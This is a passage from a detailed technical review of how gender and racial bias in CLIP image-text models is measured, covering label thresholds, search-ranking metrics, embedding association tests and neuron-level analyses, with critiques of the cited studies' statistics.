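Suppose a set has 100 women and 400 men, and 40 women and 20 men get the label "brown hair" (invented numbers). The label's overall rate is 12 per cent, so if gender made no difference, one would expect 12 women and 48 men to get it. The counts of women and men with and without the label all differ from the expected counts by 28, and χ² is 92.8. If a rarer label goes to 4 women and 2 men, women are again eight times as likely to get it, but χ² is only 8.3. Schwemmer and colleagues also applied Yates's correction, which subtracts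 0.5 from each difference before squaring it, to make the test more cautious with small counts. This reduces 8.3 to 5.6, below the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1 per cent level.

The ranking therefore places common labels above rare ones that are just as lopsided. Radford and colleagues charted the 20 most gendered labels for men and for women at the 0.5 per cent cut-off, but a place in the top 20 does not by itself show a large gender difference. A high χ² can also result from a real difference between the pictures, such as the men's neckties, rather than from bias.

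### What the cut-offs mean

If CLIP scored all 300 occupations equally, each would get 0.33 per cent. The lower cut-off, 0.5 per cent, is only one and a half times this value, and the higher one, 4 per cent, is twelve times. With the scale factor α at 100 and the other 299 labels tied, a label reaches the lower cut-off if its cosine is 0.004 above theirs, and the higher one if it is 0.025 above. Up to 199 occupations could pass the lower cut-off on a single picture, but no more than 24 could pass the higher one. If CLIP gives "nanny" 0.5 per cent on a congresswoman's picture, it has not misidentified her as a nanny in any ordinary sense.

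The probability is unlikely to be split evenly. If "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman" received 90 per cent of it, the other 297 occupations would share the remaining 10 per cent, an average of 0.034 per cent each. A label at 0.5 per cent would then be about 15 times as probable as that average, and much better evidence of an association than under an even split. Radford and colleagues don't report how the probability was spread, or how many women got the label "nanny". Such counts matter because about four-fifths of the 115th Congress were men, so if "mobster" appeared on two or three men and no women, chance could easily explain it.

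Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were of lower quality at the 0.5 per cent cut-off, but argue that differences in who gets them can still be a sign of bias. This is reasonable, because random errors would affect men and women at similar rates. The labels also match gendered associations that earlier studies had found for occupations. Raising the cut-off to 4 per cent hides "nanny" without changing the model. A program that ranked the same portraits by how well they matched the word "nanny" would still use the association, which is why the developers ask what "sufficiently" safe behaviour would look like.

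Pooling the labels creates a further problem, because the softmax makes them compete even when several are true. Suppose "executive" and "brown hair" each get 5 per cent on a man's portrait. A woman's portrait has the same cosines, except that "brown hair" scores 0.024 higher, perhaps because her hair takes up more of the picture. The weight of "brown hair" rises elevenfold, and "executive" falls to 3.3 per cent. With a 4 per cent cut-off, only the man gets the label "executive", although it fits both portraits equally well.

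The developers' results are consistent with this. "Executive" and "military person" did not appear for women at the 4 per cent threshold but appeared for both genders at 0.5 per cent. A moderate difference in how well the words fit men and women would produce the same pattern, so telling the two explanations apart would require the cosines.

### Objects and jobs beside men and women

In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) left CLIP out of a test of confidence scores because a softmax suits questions with one right answer, and one photograph can contain many objects. They instead tested how well ViT-B/32 ranks photographs by whether they contain a given object, and whether it does so equally well for pictures of men and of women.

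Hall and colleagues tested CLIP on 408 kinds of object in 25,215 photographs from Visual Genome, where people have marked and named the objects. Their measure, average precision, is 100 if every picture with the object ranks above every picture without it. CLIP was better at finding some objects in pictures of one gender, such as neckties in pictures of men. The average over all objects differed little between the genders, but the gaps for particular objects were large. They repeated the test on COCO, another set of everyday photographs, and 20 objects had a gap of more than 5 points in the same direction in both sets.

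Not all of these gaps are CLIP's mistakes. In some pictures of women, the annotators had labelled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties. Average precision also depends on how common an object is. If neckties appear in 20 per cent of the men's pictures and 2 per cent of the women's, a random ranking scores about 20 for men and 2 for women. Hall and colleagues required at least 50 pictures of each object for each gender, but they don't mention correcting for this difference.

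They also found that many of the gaps matched the direction of gender associations in word2vec, an older model trained only on news text. They suggest that language contributes to the bias, but the match could also arise because news stories and photographs both reflect what men and women usually wear or carry.

Later tests of occupation labels used photographs of people whose jobs had been labelled, so the model's answers could be marked right or wrong. In *FACET* (2023), a benchmark with labels for people's jobs and activities, ViT-B/32 recognised nurses and hairdressers better when they looked more stereotypically female. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) tested ViT-L/14 on 25,416 of the benchmark's images and found significant gender differences in 19 of 42 classes, compared with 7 for age. Failing to recognise a male nurse is clearer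 evidence of a problem than assigning a 0.5% probability to the label "nanny" for a congresswoman, because the model gets the nurse's job wrong.

### Image search with neutral words

CLIP can also search a collection by ranking its pictures against a typed query, which needs neither a label set nor a cut-off. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, took captions from COCO and from Flickr30K, a set of Flickr photographs, and replaced words such as "man" and "girl" with "person" and "child". For each query, they counted the pictures among the top K results that showed only men or only women, and averaged the normalised difference over all queries:

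Bias@K = average of (men − women) / (men + women)

A score of 0 means the gendered pictures show men and women equally often, and a score of 1 means they all show men. For the top ten results, CLIP scored 0.26 on batches of 1,000 COCO pictures and 0.36 on Flickr30K, so men appeared in roughly 63 and 68 per cent of the gendered pictures. SCAN, a search model trained on each of these datasets, had similar scores of 0.25 and 0.40.

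Wang and colleagues then deleted the 100 entries in CLIP's embeddings that carried the most information about gender, leaving 400. The score fell from 0.26 to 0.21 on COCO and from 0.36 to 0.30 on Flickr30K. The search became slightly worse. On Flickr30K, the right picture was among the top ten for 91.3 per cent of queries, down from 93.6.

The scores seem less alarming given the make-up of the datasets. COCO has more than twice as many pictures of men as of women, so even an unbiased search engine would return mostly men. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP on COCO with a random ranking and with a simple program that only matches words between gender-neutral captions. It then repeated the test after removing enough pictures of men to make the numbers equal.

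| Method | Bias@10, original set | Bias@10, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Word matching | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | −0.06 |

On the original set, CLIP returned a smaller share of men than a random ranking did. A score near zero on the balanced set does not prove that CLIP is fair, because a surplus of men for one query can cancel a surplus of women for another. Smith and colleagues therefore also used a measure that ignores which gender is in surplus. It implies that, in the top 100 results from the balanced set, the more common gender made up about 60 per cent of the gendered pictures for both CLIP and the word-matching program, compared with 54 per cent for a random ranking. The word-matching program has no information about anyone's gender, so its imbalance must come from the subjects of the pictures. In COCO, men appear more often than average in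 sports scenes and women in kitchens.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on how many men and women a collection contains. They took Google's image results for 100 occupations and compared the average cosine between each occupation's name and pictures of men with the average for pictures of women. The absolute difference averaged 0.011. With α at 100, this gap triples a label's weight relative to the others, which is enough to raise an occupation from 0.2 to about 0.6 per cent, above the developers' lower cut-off. Some of the gap is probably chance, since each occupation had at most 100 pictures, and some may come from differences in clothes and settings.

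In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the objects and backgrounds in pictures affect gender bias scores. They searched gender-balanced image sets with phrases such as "a photo of a doctor", then altered the pictures slightly and searched again. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the bias score of ViT-B/32 by 17 per cent on average. Weakly blurring the background changed it by 43 per cent on one set and by 5 to 14 per cent on the other three.

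Hirota and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks largely measure how a model responds to objects and backgrounds, and they recommend publishing this sensitivity with every bias score. If a search for a doctor returns mostly men, the user sees the same result whether CLIP responded to the faces or to the rooms behind them. The cause matters more to a developer trying to correct the model, because removing gender from the embeddings may not change how the model responds to the rooms.

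## Association tests on CLIP's embeddings

CLIP's developers measured bias by counting labels, such as how many faces the model labeled "animal" or how many congresswomen got the label "brown hair". These counts depend on the whole label set, because each label is scored against the others. Neither the CLIP paper nor the follow-up paper compares the embeddings of different groups directly. Outside researchers did this with the association test, which measures whether one group's pictures lie closer to certain words than another group's do. The test doesn't require choosing among labels, so it avoids some of the problems of label counts, but it has other problems.

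### From reaction times to cosines

The method derives from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can. In one round, they give one response to flowers and pleasant words and another to insects and unpleasant words. In a second round, they give one response to insects and pleasant words and another to flowers and unpleasant words. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link the concepts. Psychologists have used the test widely to study attitudes to race and gender.

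*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), lists the results beside the human ones. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.35 among 32 people and 1.50 in GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from web text. The effect size for associating European American names with pleasant words more than African American names was 1.17 among 26 people and 1.41 in GloVe.

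Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the same formulas to images alone. They tested two image models trained on ImageNet photographs without labels and found eight of 15 biases known from earlier research. These biases cannot have come from captions, so CLIP may also have learned some of its associations from the images themselves.

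CLIP allows a mixed version of the test that compares pictures of people with words. Its cosine similarities are also easier to interpret than GloVe's. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that distances between word embeddings have no intuitive meaning. CLIP's training, by contrast, raises the cosine similarity between an image and a text that belong together.

### The score, the effect size and the p-value

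The test needs two sets of pictures, X and Y, and two sets of texts, A and B. For a picture w, the score is its average cosine with the texts in A minus its average cosine with those in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The effect size d is the difference between the average scores of the two sets of pictures, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores of all the pictures together:

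d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / SD of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a convention for psychology in which an effect size d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the sets are equal in size, d cannot exceed 2.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The researcher pools the pictures, divides them into two sets of the original sizes in every possible way, and computes the gap between the sets each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a gap at least as large as the original one. If the grouping were unrelated to the scores, the original gap would usually fall somewhere in the middle of all the computed gaps.

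As an example, the test can be run on two photographs of flowers and two of insects, with "pleasant" and "lovely" as set A and "nasty" and "ugly" as set B. The cosine similarities are invented, but their sizes are realistic for CLIP.

| Photograph | "pleasant" | "lovely" | "nasty" | "ugly" | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower 1 | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.006 |
| Flower 2 | 0.228 | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.004 |
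| Insect 1 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.001 |
| Insect 2 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.224 | −0.001 |

The flowers' average score is 0.005 and the insects' is 0, so the gap is 0.005. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0027, so d is 0.005 / 0.0027, or 1.86, which is close to the maximum. Four pictures can be split into two pairs in six ways, and only the real split gives a gap this large, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. The separation is almost perfect but not significant, because there are too few pictures. With eight on each side there are 12,870 splits, and with twenty there are about 138 billion. Steed and Caliskan therefore warn that an insignificant result does not show an absence of bias.

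If all four scores were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.86, because the gap and the spread would shrink together. In a classifier with the scale factor α at 100, however, a gap of 0.005 raises the odds of a pleasant word over an unpleasant one by about 65 per cent, while a gap of 0.0005 raises them by 5 per cent. You also can't tell from d which label a picture would get. Insect 1, like both flowers, has a positive score, so the pleasant words fit it better on average than the unpleasant ones.

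The effect size d measures how cleanly the scores separate the two groups. It has an advantage over counting labels because if a caption scores slightly too high for every face, as a badly placed race label might, the excess cancels out when the groups are compared. If some pictures have high cosines with all texts, subtracting the mean cosine with set B removes most of that excess too.

### A human test without human subjects

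The IAT measures how strongly a person links two concepts, and its p-value shows whether a result would hold for other people. A test on a model has no participants, so its p-value shows only whether the result might be an accident of the pictures the researchers chose. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore write that their p-values and effect sizes have an entirely different meaning from the IAT's, and Steed and Caliskan also advise against comparing the two directly. GloVe's effect size of 1.50, for example, is higher than the human 1.35, but this does not mean that GloVe is more prejudiced against insects.

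Psychologists have checked that people treat the word pairs in their tests as opposites, but Hausladen and colleagues point out that no one has confirmed this for CLIP's embeddings. The result for CLIP can still be informative if it is read as a measure of how well certain captions fit certain pictures, rather than as evidence of an attitude. How far it supports a broader claim about prejudice depends on the captions and pictures.

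### "American" and "White"

In 2005, the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji found that Americans linked being American with being White, even when they said they treated all groups equally. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, adapted two of their studies for ViT-B/32 and two other models, SLIP and BLIP. They used the neutral portraits from the Chicago Face Database (CFD), so clothes and backgrounds could not explain any differences. Everyone in the portraits was recruited in the United States.

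The first test compared the faces with eight words for an in-group, such as "we", "ours" and "familiar", and eight for an out-group, such as "they" and "others". The other tests each used a single caption, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic". The table shows d for CLIP. A positive number means the words fit White faces better than the other group's faces.

| Words or caption | White–Asian | White–Black | White–Latino |
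|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words against "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| "patriotic" | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| "an immigrant to America" | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| "treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.46 means that a randomly chosen White face scores higher than a randomly chosen Asian face about 63 per cent of the time. At a d of 1.41, the figure is 84 per cent. The two groups' scores therefore overlap a lot on the "we" words and much less on the immigrant caption.

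That caption gives the clearest support for the paper's title. All three models matched it to Asian and Latino faces far more than to White ones. Asian and Latino Americans are more often immigrants than White Americans, so the association may partly come from accurate captions, but it would still mislead anyone who used it to judge a particular person. The "we" words are weaker evidence, because CLIP showed no difference between White and Black faces, and SLIP matched the words better to Latino faces than to White ones (−0.49). It is also unclear what a picture of "ourselves" would look like, since the word could accompany a photograph of anybody.

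Wolfe and Caliskan read the last row as a sign that the models associate White people less with a commitment to equality, as participants in the human study did. A simpler explanation may be that the caption contains the words "all races and backgrounds", which web pages probably use more often beside pictures of people who are not White. If a model is not very sensitive to word order, its result could depend on "races" and not on "treats equally". In SLIP, the same caption fitted White faces better than Asian or Black ones. A caption such as "a photo of someone who is fair to everybody" would test the idea without mentioning race. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that changing a prompt will sometimes change the result, and the result for each of these traits depends on one sentence.

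A test with a single caption also has no set B to subtract, so faces that fit all captions well score higher. This cannot explain the whole table, because White faces score higher on one trait and lower on another. It could explain part of a small effect, such as the 0.28 for patriotism.

Because the groups in the CFD differ in size, Wolfe and Caliskan divided by a pooled standard deviation, which averages the spread within each group and leaves out the distance between them. This version of d has no upper limit. For BLIP, the equality caption reached −3.10 with White and Black faces, which would be impossible under the other definition. For two groups of equal size, the two versions are related by

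d(all pictures) = d(pooled) / √(1 + d(pooled)²/4)

so CLIP's −1.96 would be −1.40 on the scale of the earlier formula. Small effects hardly change, but large ones from different papers are comparable only after a conversion like this.

Wolfe and Caliskan also ranked the portraits by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" each American state and the District of Columbia. They drew 108 random faces from each of the four racial groups, counted each group's share of the top 108 results, and repeated this 1,000 times. The shares correlated strongly with census figures, from 0.75 for Asian residents to 0.90 for Black residents, though CLIP overrepresented Black faces overall.

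The share of Black faces also correlated with the average IAT score of White people in the state (0.64), slightly more strongly than the true share of Black residents did (0.60). Wolfe and Caliskan treat the difference as a possible link between White people's bias and a state's image, but a gap of 0.04 over 51 places could easily be chance.

In a last experiment, CLIP guided an image generator that started from each portrait and altered it to match "an American person". After 80 steps, the foreheads of Black people were 35 per cent brighter on average. The foreheads of White people also brightened, by 15.7 per cent at their peak, so some of the lightening may come from the generator rather than the word "American". Repeating the experiment with "a person" would separate the two effects.

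### Clothing, emotion and professions

Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer thoughts and feelings to women in sexualised pictures. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models … Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) looks for a similar pattern in eight OpenAI models and one OpenCLIP model. It uses photographs from a research database in which ten White women show anger, sadness and happiness, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra.

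For each emotion, they compared 20 pictures of the women in shirts with 20 of the same women in bras. Set A contained six phrases, such as "angry person" and "angry woman", and set B contained the same phrases without the emotion. They put each phrase into five templates, including "a photo of a" and "a picture of a", which gave 30 texts per set. This design is stronger than testing a single caption because one odd phrase can't determine the result and the two sets differ by only one word.

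A second experiment used 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google's image search. The researchers left out famous people and anything suggestive. Set A described people in sexual terms, such as "person to kiss" and "person to have sex with", and set B named the profession. In the table, a positive number means the emotion words fit the fully clothed women better, or the sexual phrases fit the professional women better relative to the job titles. The emotions are the strongly expressed ones, and "ns" marks non-significant results.

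| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 ns | 0.60 | 0.37 ns | 1.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.11 ns | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 ns | 0.33 ns | −1.08 | −0.07 ns | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37 | 1.61 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

For strongly expressed anger, seven of the nine models had a significant effect in the expected direction. ViT-L/14, which CLIP's developers used for their animal and crime test, was one of the two exceptions. Its effect for happiness was large and in the opposite direction. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that "happy" may describe the pleasure of the implied viewer, or that happiness is so common in online photographs that captions seldom mention it. Neither idea explains why OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer differs so much from the smaller ones.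 Because the results vary between versions, claims about objectification in CLIP should specify the version.

The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture influenced its match with captions such as "a photo of an angry person". On average, the maps highlighted only the face when the woman wore a shirt, and the face and chest when she wore a bra. An automatic captioning program built on ViT-B/32 used words for emotion less than half as often when the woman wore a bra. These results fit the findings of the association test, at least for the smaller model.

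These results do not show that the effect is specific to women. Wolfe and colleagues note that no comparable set of photographs of men exists. CLIP might also give less weight to a man's expression when he is shirtless. Many web captions for pictures of people in underwear describe the clothes, so the model could have learned to give less weight to the face regardless of gender. The pictures tested show only ten women, so a low p-value provides little evidence about whether other women's faces would give the same result.

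The test of professions has a different weakness. A positive d can arise because the sexual phrases fit the women better, because the job titles fit the men better, or both. CLIP's developers found the label "executive" more often on congressmen than on congresswomen, so job titles fitting men better could explain much of the result for business. Separate averages for each set of phrases would show how much each contributes, but the published effect sizes combine them. The pictures may also differ in ways unrelated to gender, such as smiles and poses.

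Wolfe and colleagues argue that d also indicates how likely a bias is to affect CLIP's output, because the zero-shot classifier uses the same cosines. But as the flower example shows, a large d means only that the scores separate the groups well. The effect on the labels depends on the size of the gap and on the competing labels' scores.

### Measuring a ranking

Another group of measures works on search results. The user ranks a set of pictures by their similarity to a caption, takes the top k and compares each group's share with a desired share, usually its share of the whole set. If group g makes up a share p of the top results and its desired share is q, then

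Skew_g@k = ln (p / q)

The skew is 0 when the shares match, positive when the group is over-represented and negative when it is under-represented. MaxSkew@k is the largest skew of any group. It differs from the "Max Skew" of Al Sahili and colleagues, which compares how often two groups receive a label.

If the desired share of each gender is one half, a top 100 with 60 women has a MaxSkew of ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. If all the results show one gender, the value is ln 2, or 0.69. Chance alone produces a positive value, because one gender almost always has a slight majority. In the random ranking of Smith and colleagues' balanced COCO pictures, the more common gender averaged about 54 per cent, which would give a MaxSkew of 0.08.

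MaxSkew also measures only the largest surplus. Suppose seven racial groups are equally common in a set of photographs, but one is missing from the results and the other six appear equally often. MaxSkew is ln(7/6), or about 0.15, which is lower than in the example of 60 women in 100.

The order within the top k makes no difference to either measure. NDKL (normalised discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes it into account. At each position i, it compares the shares of the groups among the first i results, Dᵢ, with the desired shares D:

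NDKL = (1/Z) Σᵢ KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) / log₂(i + 1)

KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all groups, which is 0 when the shares match. Dividing by log₂(i + 1) gives the early positions more weight, and Z is the sum of all the weights.

For four results showing two women and two men, MaxSkew@4 is 0 in any order. NDKL is 0.28 if the order is woman, man, woman, man, and 0.45 if both women come first. No order gives an NDKL of 0, because the top result shows only one person, and so one gender. NDKL values are therefore useful mainly for comparing rankings of the same length and with the same groups.

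Hausladen and colleagues took these measures from research on candidate searches at LinkedIn and computed them for ViT-B/32, using captions about character such as "a photo of a friendly person". In the top 1,000 results, Asian faces were mostly over-represented and Black faces under-represented, while men and women were close to even. MaxSkew and NDKL were also higher for race than for gender, though part of the difference could be because the test had three races and only two genders.

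Much of the race result may reflect a general difference in how closely CLIP matches each group's faces to captions, rather than an association with friendliness. On the study's artificial faces, the average cosine with positive captions was 0.241 for Asian faces, 0.236 for White faces and 0.232 for Black faces. The neutral caption "a photo of a person" also matched Asian women best and Black men worst. Ranking by raw cosine combines this general difference with any effect of the word "friendly".

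### A search with 374 words

Most association tests use a few words chosen to test one hypothesis. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories, including crime, health, occupation, appearance and religion. They took some words from earlier studies and others from the language model GPT-3.5, keeping about 40 per cent of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list has a Western slant.

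They put each word into a caption and retrieved the 100 closest faces from FairFace's training set. To measure how evenly the results were spread over n groups, they used normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p / ln n

An H of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means that all the faces belong to one group. H is 0.97 with 60 men and 40 women and 0.47 with 90 men and 10 women, so moderate imbalances lower it only slightly. It also doesn't show which group is in the majority.

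For gender, occupations had the least even results in all four models tested. Religion, politics and education stood out as uneven for race. The models' ranking depended on the attribute measured. A large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B had the most even results by race but the least even by gender. The reverse was true of a version of CLIP that Berg and colleagues had modified to reduce gender bias.

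The top 100 are about one face in 870, and in a selection that extreme, a small difference between two groups' average scores produces a large difference in how many of each are selected. If men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and men's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, a small to medium effect, about 73 of the top 100 faces will be men. If it is a full standard deviation higher, about 97 will be. Counting the top 100 is right for a search engine, whose users see only the first results, but it is a poor guide to how CLIP represents most members of a group.

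Hamidieh and colleagues also computed an effect size over all the faces. They took a word's average cosine similarity with one group's faces, subtracted its average with all the other faces, and divided the result by the spread of similarities across the whole set. For each racial group, they listed the word in each category that scored highest in OpenCLIP. In the crime category, these were "terrorist" for Middle Eastern faces (1.05), "felon" for Black faces (0.37), "psychopath" for White faces (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino faces (0.20).

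Of these associations, only the one between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" is large. A Middle Eastern face would score higher on "terrorist" than a randomly chosen other face nearly 80 per cent of the time, but a Latino face would do so on "gang-related" only about 56 per cent of the time. A list of top words has an entry for every group, however weak the association. The top political word for Black faces was "populist", with a score of −0.07, which means it fitted them slightly worse than it fitted other faces.

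"Terrorist" appears again in the politics category, at 1.11. The difference is probably due to the template, since the study used "a photo of a [word] person" for adjectives and "a photo of a [word]" for nouns. The difference is small, which gives some confidence in the result for this word, though this is a single comparison.

The search also found associations with combinations of race and gender that tests of race or gender alone would miss. More than half the faces OpenCLIP returned for "homemaker" belonged to Indian women, while "CEO" returned mostly White men. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that such results must come from the model's own biases, because FairFace's pictures show only a face. But the pictures are snapshots that vary in expression, lighting and head position. If these differ between groups, they could also influence the ranking.

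### Changing one attribute at a time

The effect of gender or race is hard to isolate in everyday photographs. Men and women in COCO tend to appear in different settings, so Smith and colleagues used an image generator to change the gender of people in existing photographs. Hausladen and colleagues object that this doesn't control for other attributes. They ran their main experiment on the artificial faces in CausalFace, and repeated the markedness test on them too.

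CausalFace starts with 100 random faces, each in six versions that differ in race and gender. Each version has 29 variations that change only age, smile, lighting or head position. Nine people rated each image to check that the changes had worked. Since nothing else is meant to vary, a difference in CLIP's score between two versions must come from the change the generator made, a causal conclusion that comparisons of ordinary photographs can't support.

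The words came from two theories of how people judge others. One sorts judgments into warmth ("friendly", "honest") and competence ("skilled", "efficient"). The other uses agency (from "powerless" to "powerful"), beliefs (from "conservative" to "progressive") and communion (from "dishonest" to "sincere"). Together they give eight sets of adjectives. Hausladen and colleagues put each adjective into four templates and subtracted the cosine of the same caption without it:

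Δcos = cos(face, "a photo of a friendly person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person")

This removes the general advantage of faces that fit any caption about a person.

Replacing one artificial person with another of the same race and gender changed the scores more than altering any single attribute did. Smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Anyone who compares young and old people without controlling for smiles could therefore mistake an effect of smiling for an effect of age. The order of the attributes is less certain, because it depends on how large a change in smile counts as equal to a given change in age. The researchers set a minimum difference for both on the generator's scales.

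Broader smiles raised the scores for positive traits and generally lowered those for negative ones, as expected if CLIP associates expressions with traits somewhat as people do. Changes in lighting and head position raised or lowered both sets of scores together, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.79 respectively. Hausladen and colleagues infer that these attributes affect how easily the model can process a face, not how favourably it scores the person.

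Faces of frowning Black women had the lowest scores of any group on seven of the eight sets of adjectives. As the smile grew, their scores for warmth and competence rose more steeply than any other group's, and with the broadest smiles, they had the highest competence score of all. Hausladen and colleagues describe this as a strong pattern of bias.

Frowning faces scored low on negative traits such as "dishonest" and "threatening" as well as on positive ones. This pattern resembles the effect of lighting more than an unfavorable association. CLIP may represent these faces in a way that poorly matches any word for character. The women would still be treated differently, since they would rank lower in a search for "a competent person", but they would also rank lower in a search for "a dishonest person". The steep rise in competence scores with a smile is harder to explain this way.

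Black women also differed from the other groups in how their scores changed with age. On CausalFace, their warmth was high in youth, lowest in middle age and higher again later, while White women's did the opposite. The pattern did not appear in FairFace or UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues attribute this to noise from the uncontrolled attributes of real photographs, but random noise should largely average out over the 38,744 faces they used from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace. Either another attribute changes with age in the real photographs and hides the pattern, or the pattern comes from how the generator renders older Black women. The raters found no sign that the changes made to the generated faces worked better for some groups, though the researchers did measure small differences in brightness between groups. Labelling the smiles in FairFace and comparing only faces with similar expressions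 would help decide between the explanations.

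## Neurons and attention heads linked to social groups

Association tests compare finished embeddings, so they can't show which parts of the image encoder produce an association. Goh and colleagues looked for such parts by studying single neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the previous layer's output, and "fires" when that number is high. Later studies examined attention heads, which are larger components of Vision Transformers, and measured how CLIP's labels change when a head stops responding to the picture.

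### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in four CLIP models but focused on RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold. They studied the roughly 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer, just before the encoder forms the embedding.

Their first method synthesises a picture that excites a neuron. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. The second method runs real images through the model and lists those with the highest activations. Each method helps interpret the other. For example, if a neuron's top photographs all show surfers, the neuron might respond to the people, the boards or the sea, and the synthetic picture may show which. The researchers also made pictures of English words and recorded which excited each neuron most.

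The researchers judged that 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons had one understandable theme (confidence interval 64 to 88) and that another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. They chose the neurons' names after looking at many pictures, so a name like "Middle East neuron" is an interpretation.

A neuron's strongest responses can also misrepresent what it usually responds to. For one of three Africa neurons, the researchers collected over 400 images across the range of activations and labelled them without seeing the activation values. Flags and country names produced the strongest activations, but the moderate ones, which are far more common, mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people shown. The paper includes similar charts for a Donald Trump neuron and a mental illness neuron, but not for the neurons that the researchers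 considered biased.

### The flagged neurons

In its announcement of the study, OpenAI gave three examples of neurons in RN50x4 whose associations could harm how people are represented. Unit 1895, a "Middle East" neuron, is associated with terrorism. Unit 395, an "immigration" neuron, responds to Latin America. Unit 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which OpenAI compared to earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models.

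Goh and colleagues also found the link with terrorism in the activations of a whole layer, not just one neuron. They fed the model pictures of words and subtracted the average activations over 10,000 words. "Muslims" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Terrorist", higher than any other word that did not contain "terror". This test used only written words, but Hamidieh and colleagues later found that an OpenCLIP model matched "terrorist" unusually strongly with Middle Eastern faces, so the association is not limited to text or to one network.

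OpenAI expected the biases to persist "whether fine-tuned or used zero-shot". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. An association could plausibly survive this, because learning to sort furniture, for instance, might do little to change how a model represents people. OpenAI reported no experiment that tested the prediction. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, thought a fairly small number of training examples designed to break an association could remove it. Both views could be right if targeted training removes associations that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

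### Why a shared neuron need not cause a wrong label

It is tempting to connect unit 1257 with the developers' finding that CLIP put animal labels on 14 per cent of Black faces. However, a neuron that responds to two things does not necessarily make the model label one as the other. Goh and colleagues' simplified account of the classifier shows why. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score of label k is approximately

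zₖ = Σₙ xₙ · wₙₖ

where xₙ is the activation of neuron n, and wₙₖ is a weight that depends on the label's caption. The neuron's effect on the choice between labels j and k is therefore

xₙ · (wₙⱼ − wₙₖ)

The two methods for studying neurons show which pictures make xₙ large. They don't show the weights for "gorilla" and for the competing labels.

Suppose unit 1257 has an activation of 2 on a Black man's face and weights of 0.004 for "gorilla" and 0.006 for "Black man" (invented numbers, scaled so that the scores are cosines). It adds 0.008 to the score for "gorilla" and 0.012 to the score for "Black man", so it makes the insulting label less likely to win. If the label set has "human being" instead of "Black man", with a weight of 0.001, the neuron adds only 0.002 to that label's score, which is 0.006 less than it adds to "gorilla". With the scale factor α at 100, this difference raises the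 odds of "gorilla" over "human being" by about 80 per cent. The neuron can therefore reduce or increase the risk of the insult, depending on the label set, and other neurons may outweigh it in either case.

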